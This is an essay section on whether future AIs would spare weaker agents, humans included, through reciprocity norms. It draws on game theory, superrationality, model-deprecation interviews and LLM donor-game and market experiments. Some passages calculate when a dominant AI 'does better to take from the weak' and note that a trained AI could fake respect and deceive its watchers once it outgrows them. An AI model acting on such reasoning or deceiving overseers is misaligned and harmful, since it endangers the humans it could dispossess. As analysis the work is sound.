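### How quickly newer models take the lead

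AI models overtake one another quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

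This supports the premise that an AI can expect others to overtake it, but an AI can lose first place without becoming defenceless. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.4 Pro scores 157.9 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, scores 161.3, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The gap grows with time, and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores only 129.3. If future AIs follow the same pattern, a displaced leader would have a year or more in which it could still help enforce a norm that protected it.

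### What a retired model could lose

On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus, the model that took the lead from GPT-4 in early 2024. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to make room for new ones. According to The Decoder, the public can normally no longer use a retired model, although Anthropic keeps a copy.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and keeping them means Anthropic could run the model again. It also promised to interview each model about its retirement and keep a report. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

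Anthropic went further for Claude 3 Opus. Paying users can still talk to it, and after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections, the company gave it a newsletter. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company is not promising this for every model because each additional model adds to running costs. The company's stated reasons for the policy include users' wishes, researchers' needs, safety, and uncertainty about whether models have moral status. Humans made these decisions, so the decisions are not evidence of a norm among AIs.

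The interviews are also weak evidence that models care about what happens to them after retirement. In a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (2025), Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 3.6 as generally neutral about its retirement. The model asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Claude 3 Opus said it was at peace with retiring but hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Anthropic warns that the interview context can bias such answers.

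Barnett's argument works only if an outdated AI has something that newer AIs could take. A model in storage has no property and isn't pursuing any goals. It might prefer to be run again, but it could act on that preference only before it was retired, by treating weaker agents well in the hope that newer AIs would do the same for it.

Barnett did not claim that the models of 2024 met this condition. That December he described them as "ephemeral input-output machines" that neither legal threats nor legal rights could influence. He expected longer memories and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) to produce AIs with lasting goals. In his view, acting coherently over a long time is what matters for legal rights, whether a system does so because it has a stable sense of identity or because it keeps pursuing the same goal.

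Another commenter, Austin, suggested that the law should give rights to something like a company, with its own charter, history and accounts, rather than to a model such as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Models would do its thinking, as employees do for McDonald's. An AI of this kind could own property and would have much to lose. But it could replace its model with a newer one whenever it fell behind, so it would have less reason to expect to become weak. The discarded model would be weak, but it would own nothing and have no say in how the company treated humans.

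## The rule of treating the weak as one hopes the stronger will treat oneself

Several writers on AI safety have proposed that agents who might meet someone stronger should treat the weak as they hope the stronger will treat them. Even an AI that could build perfectly loyal successors would be in this position, because it might meet a stronger agent from elsewhere. Barnett's norm would hold among AIs that succeed one another in a single society, but this rule would also bind strangers from different planets, and the weak would need neither a sponsor nor anything to trade.

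### A chain of civilisations

Suppose civilisation B discovers civilisation A, which is much weaker. If B takes whatever it wants, B gets 3 and A gets 0. If B spares A, each gets 2. A cannot retaliate, so B does better by taking, as long as nobody else is involved. Later C, which is stronger than B, discovers B and has the same choice, and after that D discovers C.

If every civilisation in the chain takes from its weaker neighbour, one in the middle gets 3 from that neighbour and 0 from its stronger one. If they all spare their weaker neighbours, it gets 2 from each neighbour, or 4 in total. The weakest civilisation, A, gets 2 instead of 0 and gives up nothing. Only the strongest loses, getting 2 instead of 3, because it has no stronger neighbour to spare it.

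Restraint costs B 1 and may save it 2. Let r be the discounted chance that a stronger agent comes, knows what B did and applies the rule. Restraint is at least as good when

2r ≥ 1, which simplifies to r ≥ 1/2.

The discount matters because civilisations may wait a very long time for a visit. If B values each year at 99% of the year before, a punishment more than 68 years away cannot deter B, even if it is certain. At 99.9% the limit is about 690 years, and at 99.99% about 6,900.

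The stakes may also be more lopsided than in this example. If B lost only 0.01 by sparing A, r would have to be only 0.005. Much of the disagreement about the rule is about whether the strong lose so little by sparing the weak.

### Why the simplest version undermines itself

Under the simplest version of the rule, each civilisation must treat a weaker one at least as well as the weaker one treated those below it. If the weaker one harmed somebody, the stronger one is free to harm it. This looks like a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a civilisation that harms the weak loses 2 later and its punisher gains 1.

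But suppose B harms A and C then arrives. C would gain 1 by harming B. When D comes, it will find that C harmed a weaker civilisation, and the rule, read literally, leaves D free to harm C, so C faces the same calculation as B did. If r is above 1/2, C does better to spare B, although B is guilty. B can foresee this and harm A without fear. If r is below 1/2, C will harm B, but the threat was then too small to deter B.

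Image scoring fails in a village for much the same reason, and adding good standing fixes both rules. Under the revised rule, a civilisation loses its good standing only by harming another that still has it. If B has lost its standing, C can harm B and keep its own, so C gets 3 instead of 2 and D still spares it. This makes the threat against B credible, and the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium as long as r is at least 1/2 for every civilisation in the chain.

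| What B did to A | What C did to B | D's response under the simple rule | D's response under good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spared it | Spared it | Spares C | Spares C |
| Spared it | Harmed it | Harms C | Harms C |
| Harmed it | Spared it | Spares C | Spares C |
| Harmed it | Harmed it | Harms C | Spares C |

Under the simple rule, D needs to know only what C did, but under the repaired rule it also needs to know about A and B, because a justified attack on B looks just like an unjustified one. A and B may both be gone by the time D arrives, leaving C as the only witness. C also has a reason to lie, since it gains 1 if it can take from an innocent B and pass the theft off as punishment.

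Suppose the discounted chance that D comes and applies the rule is 0.9. C will spare an innocent B if D would disbelieve a false accusation at least five-ninths of the time. C will harm a guilty B if D would believe a true accusation at least four-ninths of the time. D can easily meet both conditions if it has good evidence. If it has none, it cannot tell true accusations from false ones, and it meets both conditions only by believing exactly four-ninths of all accusations.

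This kind of balanced randomness broke down in Bhaskar's model of pensions, leaving the old with no support. If the result carries over to civilisations, everyone in the chain would harm the weak.

Even with good evidence, the repaired rule is only one equilibrium. "Always take" is another, just as "never help" was for the farmers. Supporters of the rule expect agents to move to the equilibrium that leaves nearly all of them better off, so they recommend adopting the rule early. But even if a stronger civilisation is sure to come, and the wait reduces its mercy to 90% of its value, r reaches 1/2 only if at least 56% of stronger civilisations already follow the rule. An early adopter in a universe of takers loses 1 and gets nothing back. It may also have little chance to learn from experience, since it might meet a stronger civilisation only once.

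### An alliance that nobody has to sign

Ryo, in *All of Ryo's Comments + Replies*, defends a version of this rule called super-cooperation. A strong agent that treats weaker ones well is following the rule of an alliance that includes many agents stronger than itself. It can join without contacting anyone, and can hope for the stronger members' help when it meets them. Ryo argues that no other alliance could have more actual or potential members, because any agent may have a stronger one above it.

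Agents might lie about their strength or past behavior, so Ryo thinks super-cooperation would need very good networks of investigators, along with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a claim without revealing anything else. If these worked across interstellar distances, they could give D the history it needs. Ryo accepts that the idea needs more concrete and empirical work.

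The alliance with the most members may not be the strongest. A thousand members with a power of 1 each are together weaker than one outsider with a power of 10,000. The weak are safe in such an alliance only if enough of the strong belong to it, and having many weak members gives the strong little reason to join.

An informal computer simulation gives some idea of what a protective alliance could do. The players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in a single round by defecting (refusing to cooperate), whatever the other does. Each player's points are also its power. They affect what it wins or loses in later meetings, and a player dies if its points fall to zero. A player that defects first against a non-aggressor gets the label "aggressor".

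Some players use tit-for-tat, which means that they begin by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. Three other strategies matter most for the results:

- An Opportunist defects when it is the stronger player and otherwise plays tit-for-tat.
- An Enforcer plays tit-for-tat but opens by defecting against aggressors.
- An Avenger never forgives a player who defects against it, and also retaliates against aggressors who attacked somebody else.

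When the population included Avengers, the strategies that never attacked first won the great majority of long games. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlived everybody else, and Enforcers were not enough to prevent this. In the standard setting, 60 of 150 players never attacked first. About 15 of these (25%) were still alive after 200 rounds, compared with less than 1% of the others. When 50 Avengers faced 50 Opportunists, 25 Avengers survived on average and no Opportunists did.

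A second version replaced the public label with alliances. Players became allies by cooperating, and an attack on one turned all its allies against the attacker. This made little difference. When observers mistook the victim for the attacker half the time, an Opportunist won slightly more often and fewer peaceful players survived. The programmer attributes this to aggressive players attacking their own allies until one of them gets caught.

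These results are encouraging for players of modest strength, because Avengers punish attacks on others. But three-quarters of the peaceful players still died in the standard setting. Every living player, however weak, could benefit a partner by cooperating, so nobody was in the old man's position. And Avengers punish because they are programmed to, so the simulation doesn't show whether C would want to punish B.

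*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* reports a less hopeful result for isolated pairs. It uses mathematical models and simulated populations to study direct reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma and in the snowdrift game, where each player would rather do a job alone than leave it undone. In both games, cooperation declined as the difference in power grew. Strategies that accounted for who was stronger, as the Opportunist's does, gained an advantage in the repeated snowdrift game but not in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two sets of results are compatible because the Avengers provide outside punishment, which isolated pairs lack.

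### Training AIs to expect someone smarter

Developers might train AI systems to expect to meet stronger agents. In a forum post, ozb suggests training AIs by reward in an environment where agents differ enormously in intelligence, so that nearly every agent can assume it will eventually meet a much smarter one. The agents would need one another's help to obtain resources, and several of them could together defeat a smarter one. Each AI would also learn to detect and defeat newcomers that disturbed this balance. In such an environment, ozb hopes, AIs would learn to respect less intelligent agents because they wanted more intelligent ones to respect them.

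The designers can make r as high as they like in this environment, but once the AI leaves it, r depends on the real world. If training has taught the AI to calculate, it will notice that humans cannot gang up on it and that no smarter agent is about to arrive, and it will lose its reason for restraint. If training has instead given it a settled dislike of harming the weak, the restraint may last, but it would no longer depend on reciprocity.

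The AI might also learn to seem respectful without being so. A defender of the rule could answer that sincere concern for others is hard to fake when many clever agents are watching, and that designers could make cooperation unusually rewarding. These points help only until the AI grows smarter than all the agents watching it, because it could then deceive them without losing their help.

An environment of this sort also needs a definition of "agent". If an AI earns its reward by pleasing other agents, it could create many simple programs that are always pleased with it. If the definition depends on how intelligent something is relative to the AI, a sufficiently advanced AI might not count humans as agents.

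### Cooperation without a meeting or a record

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld) argues for restraint towards the weak even if no stronger agent will ever learn of it. The argument builds on an idea Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Suppose 20 people must each choose whether to cooperate or defect without talking to the others. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gains $5, whatever the others do. But if they all reason in the same way, they will either all cooperate and get $38 each, or all defect and get $5 each. Hofstadter concluded that they should cooperate, because each person's choice is strong evidence of what the others will choose.

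People who judge a decision only by the effects it causes reject this reasoning, because one player's choice does not influence the others. Oesterheld accepts it and points out that the people one helps need not be the people whose choices resemble one's own.

In the donation ladder, a long list of people each decide whether to give $5 to those further down or keep $2 for themselves. Nobody can help anyone higher up, so even if they play many times, no one can repay a benefactor. But nobody knows her own place on the list, and a player can reason that someone above her probably thinks as she does. If she gives, that person has probably given too, and she can expect $5, compared with $2 if they both keep their money.

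Oesterheld applies this to a civilisation that discovers a much more primitive one. The leader's advisers recommend destroying it and using its resources. If she thinks her decision is similar enough to those of stronger civilisations elsewhere, she has a reason to refuse, even though the primitive civilisation can do nothing for her.

How similar the decisions must be depends on the stakes. Take the difference between the chance that the other agent helps if I help and the chance that it helps if I don't. In Oesterheld's simplest case, helping is worthwhile when

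benefit received × this difference > cost of helping.

With the numbers from the chain of civilisations, the benefit is 2 and the loss from helping is 1, so the difference must be above 1/2 for me to help. This is the same threshold as for r, with similarity of reasoning in place of the chance of a visit. If the other agent makes the same choice as I do 80% of the time, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so I should help. At 70%, the difference is 0.4, so I should not.

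This version removes the problem of D's evidence, since D does not have to know anything about A, B or C. An agent also gains nothing by pretending to be generous. Ordinary reciprocity rewards an agent that merely looks generous, but on Oesterheld's argument, faking generosity is evidence only that others are faking it too.

It is hard to say how similar the decisions are. Two copies of one program may choose alike almost every time, but an AI built on Earth and a far more advanced alien might reason quite differently. Oesterheld calls the thesis "extraordinary" and thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings on Earth, where we usually have other evidence of what people will do. The thesis therefore depends on a universe large enough to contain many agents who think alike.

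### Norms that distant minds might share

A related proposal replaces these separate bargains with norms. Civilisations that can't communicate might each ask which norms all the others would accept, and arrive at a few simple ones. One likely candidate is a norm against crossing another's boundary without consent, whether that boundary is a skin, the walls of a home or the edge of a solar system. This norm would protect weak civilisations as well as strong ones.

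This seems to lead to an endless regress, in which each civilisation waits to learn what the others think that it thinks. Payor's lemma, a result in logic, offers a way to avoid this. Let x mean "everyone keeps the norm". Suppose everyone's policy is to keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true, and everyone can prove that the others have this policy. If x had a proof, then "a proof of x makes x true" would have one too, because that statement follows from x. The policy would then make everyone keep the norm. So a proof of x would make x true. This argument is the proof that the policy requires, so everyone keeps the norm.

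The lemma solves the regress for agents that have already adopted the policy, but it gives a strong agent no reason to adopt the policy if that agent would do better without it. The proponent of these shared norms accepts a similar limit and strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is even more sceptical of reciprocity as a strategy. He thinks that humans return favours because evolution gave them the impulse, and that other kinds of mind may not find reciprocity useful. In his view, it is strategic only for agents that use logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent considers how its choice is linked to other agents' reasoning about it. He thinks even these agents have reason to reciprocate only towards others that use logical decision theory, predict well and have bargaining power.

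If Yudkowsky means this to cover repeated dealings, it is too strict. A player who considers only what its choices cause will still cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner if the game is likely to continue, even though tit-for-tat makes no predictions. One could answer that such a partner has bargaining power, since it can change what the player gets later. This answer preserves only the last of Yudkowsky's conditions, but that condition matters most to the weak, because they lack such power even in repeated dealings.

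This leaves two possibilities for humans without leverage. AIs might reciprocate out of a habit that no longer benefits them, or how they treat humans might be linked to how they treat one another. The rule of treating the weak as one hopes the stronger will treat oneself is meant to supply that link.

### Whether an agent can know that it is the strongest

Nathan Helm-Burger answered Ryo's argument with a fable in which a lion is told that dragons will punish him for eating gazelles. The lion looks around, sees only "a big empty universe" and keeps eating them. Ryo replied that the dragons may be far away or hard to detect, and that an AI would have to consider whom it might meet over millions or billions of years. On this view, the crucial question is why humans have seen no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe (Fermi's paradox).

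An AI that looks for stronger agents and finds none should become less confident that any are within reach, especially if its search was likely to find them. Suppose it starts out 80% confident that there is one. If its search had a 50% chance of finding such an agent, its confidence should fall to 67%, which is still above the threshold of 1/2. If the search had a 90% chance, its confidence should fall to 29%, and it would do better to take from the weak. Ryo accepts that if life is very rare, and the expansion of the universe puts most of it out of reach, an AI could be justified in ignoring the rule completely.

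When the strongest civilisations are confident enough to take, weaker ones can also lose their reason for restraint. Suppose each civilisation will meet one other, picked at random, and all of them know their own rank. Those in the top half have a less than even chance of meeting someone stronger, so they take. A civilisation in the bottom half now gains from restraint only if it meets a stronger one that is also in the bottom half. That chance is below 1/2 as well, so it also takes. If restraint required less sacrifice, this would happen in smaller steps but still reach every civilisation. For example, if r had to be only 0.1, the top tenth would take, then the next tenth, and so on to the bottom.

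The rule breaks down on Oesterheld's donation ladder if the players know their positions, much as a pension scheme does if people know which generation is the last. Oesterheld concludes that ignorance can be useful. If civilisations conceal themselves, none of them can be sure of its rank. Someone who will meet three others and knows nothing about their relative strength has a 3/4 chance of meeting at least one that is stronger, so the rule can hold. Agents could also bind themselves to the rule before they learn their rank, and Oesterheld thinks they would all do so if they could. An AI that became stronger than humans would learn very little from that about its rank among everyone else, so it might still have time to commit to the rule.

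### Where the protected class begins

AIs could adopt the rule among themselves and apply it only to agents above human level. The usual reply is that a stronger AI could then draw the line higher and exclude them. Oesterheld warns that if we even look for exclusion rules that favour us, we have reason to expect others to do the same.

As with Barnett's norm, the strength of this answer depends on how much the line adds to an AI's own danger. With the numbers from the chain, drawing the line is a bad choice for the AI only if it raises the AI's chance of being excluded by at least 50 percentage points, or by at least half a point if the AI loses only 0.01 by sparing humans. But some lines carry much less risk than others. For instance, an AI might protect every agent that can travel between stars, and be fairly sure that anyone strong enough to threaten it could see that it qualified.

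Oesterheld also says that agents can safely exclude those that do not cooperate superrationally at all, because every superrational agent knows that this exclusion will never apply to it. This would presumably exclude animals and small children. Adults who follow the argument might qualify, but similarity is a matter of degree, and a far more capable AI might find human decisions too unlike its own for helping humans to be worthwhile.

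### Enforcers whom nobody has seen

Some versions of the argument rely on powerful observers who may already exist, such as advanced aliens, time travellers, or the operators of a computer simulation in which we live. An AI could not hide what it did to humans by destroying them and recreating them later, because light leaving Earth would carry the evidence to distant observers.

In one such argument, each of these three possibilities has a 50% chance of being true, so the chance that at least one is true is 87.5%. But the 50% figures are not based on evidence, and at 5% each, the combined chance is 14%. The observers must also care what happens to humans and be willing to punish an AI on their behalf. If half of them would, r is about 0.07 before any discount for delay. This is far below 1/2, though it would be enough if the AI lost only 0.01 by sparing humans.

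When chances this small decide the matter, other small chances count too. An observer might want the resources that humans use, or might punish AIs that keep potential rivals alive. The AI would have to subtract the chances of these from r, and it has hardly any evidence about either kind of observer.

Helm-Burger also asked how much comfort the last gazelle would take from the thought that an alien might someday punish the lions. Punishing the lions afterward does nothing for the gazelles they killed. Gazelles benefit only if every lion strong enough to kill them believes beforehand that punishment might come.

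### What it costs to spare the weak

An alliance needs resources to communicate with its members, defend them and settle their disputes. For some very strong agents, an alliance that included humanity might take more resources than humanity could return. Ryo replies that including the weak would probably take few resources and that the strong would supply them. Humans would not have to return them in any case, since an AI that spares humans hopes to be rewarded by someone stronger. But the resources required are still a reason against restraint, and the reward has to be large or likely enough to justify using them.

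Following the rule may also affect which agents survive to apply it. In Helm-Burger's fable, lions who do not believe in dragons eat more gazelles and have more offspring than lions who do. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size, and the one that takes from the weak grows by 10% a century while the one that protects them grows by 9%. After 10,000 years, the protector is about 40% as large as the taker. If they then meet, the protector may face a stronger agent that does not follow the rule.

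A fixed reserve would require the AI to give up much less. An AI that left humans one solar system and settled a thousand others would lose about 0.1 per cent of its territory, and need not grow more slowly afterwards. Ryo has something like this in mind, with humans on a small "island" while the alliance concentrates on becoming powerful enough to resist selfish rivals. Ryo also expects that an AI with doubts about the argument might help humans only enough to reduce a possible punishment, leaving humans somewhere between catastrophe and utopia.

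## How present AI agents treat weaker partners

Researchers can test how present AI agents treat one another, though not how future AIs will treat humans. Most of these agents run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of human writing. In the main experiments, every agent can give something, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model would treat an agent that cannot.

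### How language models judge a donor

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models short scenes in which one person needs something, such as food or money, and another helps or refuses. They told the model whether it already thought the person in need was good or bad, then asked it to call the other person "good" or "bad". The team varied the names, wording and circumstances across 43,200 scenes to estimate how often each model approves of helping or refusing each kind of recipient.

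Every model except Llama 2 7B, a small and early one, generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. The models disagreed about bad recipients. The table lists four possible rules and the share of encounters in which donors helped when a simulated population of 100 adopted each one. Everyone in the simulation shared the same opinion of each person, and recipients gained five times what donors gave up.

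| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Encounters in which the donor helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most models fell somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Older and smaller models were usually closer to image scoring, while newer and larger ones were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

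Image scoring offers some protection to someone who never gives, like the old man. Simple standing offers less, and stern judging offers the least. As models have moved towards simple standing, their judgments have therefore become better at sustaining cooperation among people who can give, but worse at protecting someone who can't.

The ranking changes when people don't share their opinions of one another. Llama 3.3 70B's rule then produces almost no cooperation, a weakness Hilbe and colleagues also found in stern judging. Rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, still produce a moderate amount of cooperation.

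Developers can shift these judgments with a short instruction. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all the models they tried moved towards image scoring. That shift reduces cooperation where everyone shares the same opinions, but it would help the old man.

The donors in these scenes all have something to give, and they either help or refuse. Adding a sentence such as "Liam has no money himself" would test whether models excuse donors who cannot help. The models' verdicts already varied with the circumstances and with the gender and apparent background of the names, so this detail could well affect them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

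### Generosity across generations of agents

When its own resources are at stake, a model may not follow the standard by which it judges donors. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a donor game in groups of twelve, with every agent in a group running on the same model. Each agent began with 10 units. In each round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, but the donor could see the share of resources the recipient had given in the previous round, the share that agent's recipient had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

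Vallinder and Hughes ran the game for ten generations, five times for each of three models, all of which their developers have since replaced. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents in each generation survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became much more generous in three of their five runs. GPT-4o groups gave less over time in every run, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups sometimes improved before collapsing. Claude's success seems to have depended on how the first generation behaved. Its three successful groups began by giving an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, and the two that failed began at 44% and 47%.

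Some of the example strategies in Vallinder and Hughes are precise enough to show what an agent that never gives would receive. One Claude agent in the tenth generation would give about 79% of its resources if the recipient and the earlier donors it could see had each given 60%. It would still give at least 25% to a recipient that had given nothing. A GPT-4o agent from the same generation would probably give such a recipient less than 10%. These are single examples, but they suggest that a group can strongly reward generosity and still give something to ungenerous agents.

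The record was also fair to poor agents in one respect. It showed what each agent gave as a percentage, so an agent that gave 2 of its 4 units looked as generous as one that gave 20 of its 40. But the experiment removed the poorest half of each group, and the other agents could not vote to keep them.

In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer as a group. Claude agents did it in less than 0.1% of encounters, and their average resources rose.

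Vallinder and Hughes point out a weakness in their design. In Claude's best run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Generosity may therefore have spread because Claude tends to revise any advice in a generous direction, even if generous strategies were no more successful. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a neutral condition, in which strategies pass between generations without selection. It does not replicate the donor game, because it uses a market whose rules the agents do not know.

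### Taking turns or forming a caste

Everyone can prosper together in the donor game, but *MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) studies a game in which somebody has to lose each round. Each of five players presses one of four buttons and wins $10 if nobody else presses the same one. At most three players can win a round, and the game continues for an indefinite number of rounds.

Players can settle into castes, in which the same three of the five players win every round. They can also take turns, so that each player wins three rounds in five and averages $6. Santos-Lang and Homan chose the game because they think it resembles the fear that advanced AI will keep control of resources and treat humans like pets. They argue that sufficiently intelligent players would take turns, and that a machine that kept humans in a lower caste would be playing badly.

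Santos-Lang and Homan's proof gives less assurance than this suggests. It compares what the lowest-ranked player gets in a caste with what that player would get if everybody took turns, and it assumes that the others will switch if that player does. But the three winners would drop from $10 a round to $6, so they have no obvious reason to follow. Santos-Lang and Homan say that any player who leaves a caste while the others stay seems to end up worse off. A caste is therefore much like the rival convention among the providers, where nobody gained by being the only one to leave.

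Either loser can keep pressing a winner's button, which makes the winner lose too and leaves the loser no worse off. This could force the winners to share, but only because the losers can do damage. If the winners could lock their buttons, the losers would be as weak as the old man with the well.

Players who take turns may also exclude someone on the grounds that he cannot learn to take turns. Santos-Lang and Homan call this gaslighting. The others keep taking the victim's turns until his losses make him look incapable, and then stop reserving turns for him. With three players and two buttons, turn-taking lets each player win a third of the time, but two players who exclude the third can each win half the time. Sugden's workers excused a member who could not contribute, whereas these players use a member's apparent inability as a reason to give him nothing.

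Santos-Lang and Homan then described the game with five players and four buttons to five models and asked them to recommend a move for every player. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended a caste. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking proposed a rotation, in which players move off the losing button one by one. GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview recommended moves that did not even maximize the number of winners, and DeepSeek-V3 could not justify its proposal convincingly. Santos-Lang and Homan judged that all five models failed, because passing also required the best strategy and a persuasive argument for it. However, Gemini's rotation was much better than Claude's caste for the players who would otherwise always lose.

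This was a preliminary trial with a few prompts, and newer models have since replaced all five models tested. The models were also planning for a whole group and had no winnings of their own to protect, so their advice may not show how they would play themselves.

### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

The clearest evidence about unequal agents comes from a market for second-hand goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings on their behalf. Each agent had $100 to spend and could close deals without consulting the person it represented. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel runs. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

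| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as even) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |

The average item sold for about $20, so a person with the weaker agent lost about an eighth of that on each sale or purchase. The loss was sometimes much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

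People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This split is compatible with chance, but the group was small, and a statistically significant difference would have required at least 20 to prefer Opus, so some people may have noticed a difference that the survey could not detect.

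Both sides agreed to every deal, so the weaker agents were probably still better off trading than not. Like Marty in Stark's example, they got a smaller share of the gain. The cause seems to have been skill rather than harshness, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The people the agents represented bore the losses. If such differences are hard to see, the losers have no reason to complain or take their business elsewhere, even when they could.

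The weakest models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where agents bargained over supply contracts, the least capable group of models did this in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for mid-range and top models. A simple automatic check on profit would prevent this. Among mid-range and top models, the more capable one did not always get the better deal. The company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of its gains than its capability was, and how patient its instructions told it to be mattered most.

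A model can also be strong because of its position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents haggled over a price while one or both had a better alternative to a deal or more time. In bargaining theory, an agent with a better alternative should hold out for more, but the models conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. They were probably ignoring their bargaining power rather than being generous to the weaker side, because weak sellers also opened with extremely high prices. Later models may learn to use that power.

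An agent can also be at a disadvantage because it is slow. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as great an advantage as making a better offer. A seller with a slow agent could therefore lose most of its customers even if nobody tried to exploit it.

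### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers also write rules about how their models should treat others. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too. Claude need not follow their instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the people on the other side but not represent their interests.

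This courtesy depends on how the other agent behaves, not on what it can give. An agent with nothing to offer can still qualify by being polite, whereas a village that judged agents by their donations would soon hold its failure to give against it. But the rule does not require generosity, so an Opus agent that politely sells a weaker agent a broken bike for $65 does not violate the rule.

### Why a model might be kind

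A model that helps a weaker partner may expect something in return, or it may be following a rule that its developer trained into it. It may also be imitating the human text it learned from, in which people often help those in need. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do when helping no longer benefits it.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents help because they expect something in return. Its agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice. In one version, only the two players knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient could publish a comment about the donor for everyone to read. The table shows how often agents donated when the game had no fixed end. Reasoning models are those the team classed as stronger at working through a problem before answering.

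| Model | Type | Without public comments | With public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |

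The reasoning models gave only when a good reputation could benefit them later. They gave less when future payoffs counted for less, and rarely gave when the game had a known end. Even when it had nothing to gain, GPT-4o mini gave more than a third of the time. The results show that reasoning models can identify when giving benefits them. Because Zhu and colleagues had instructed every agent to pursue its own interest, the results do not show whether these models would be unkind without that instruction.

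The team also added an agent that always refused to give and never commented. As news of its refusals spread, the others gave it less and less. They might also give less to an agent that could not give. But because the comments were in ordinary language, a recipient could have written that the donor had nothing to give, which a mark of good or bad cannot express.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them either that future partners would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and models trained mainly to follow instructions only 3.9 points more often. Expected reciprocity can explain these differences, but not the cooperation that remained when the choice was anonymous. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters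 (the numbers a model learns in training), so larger ones may behave differently.

One of the instruction-following models, Llama 3.1 8B, kept cooperating with partners who had just betrayed it, sometimes more than before. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance". It might come from training a model to be agreeable. It would help exploitative partners as well as weak ones.

Hiding the record is a good first step, but it cannot separate all three explanations. Engelmann and Fischbacher found that people give more when others are watching, so a model that imitates people might do the same without expecting any return. A better test would also include a community that penalises anyone who helps the weak, as a village using stern judging would. The model would have to know that the recipient cannot give.

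| Change to the experiment | If the model expects a return | If it follows a trained rule | If it imitates human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later partners cannot see the record | Helps less | Helps as before | Probably helps less |
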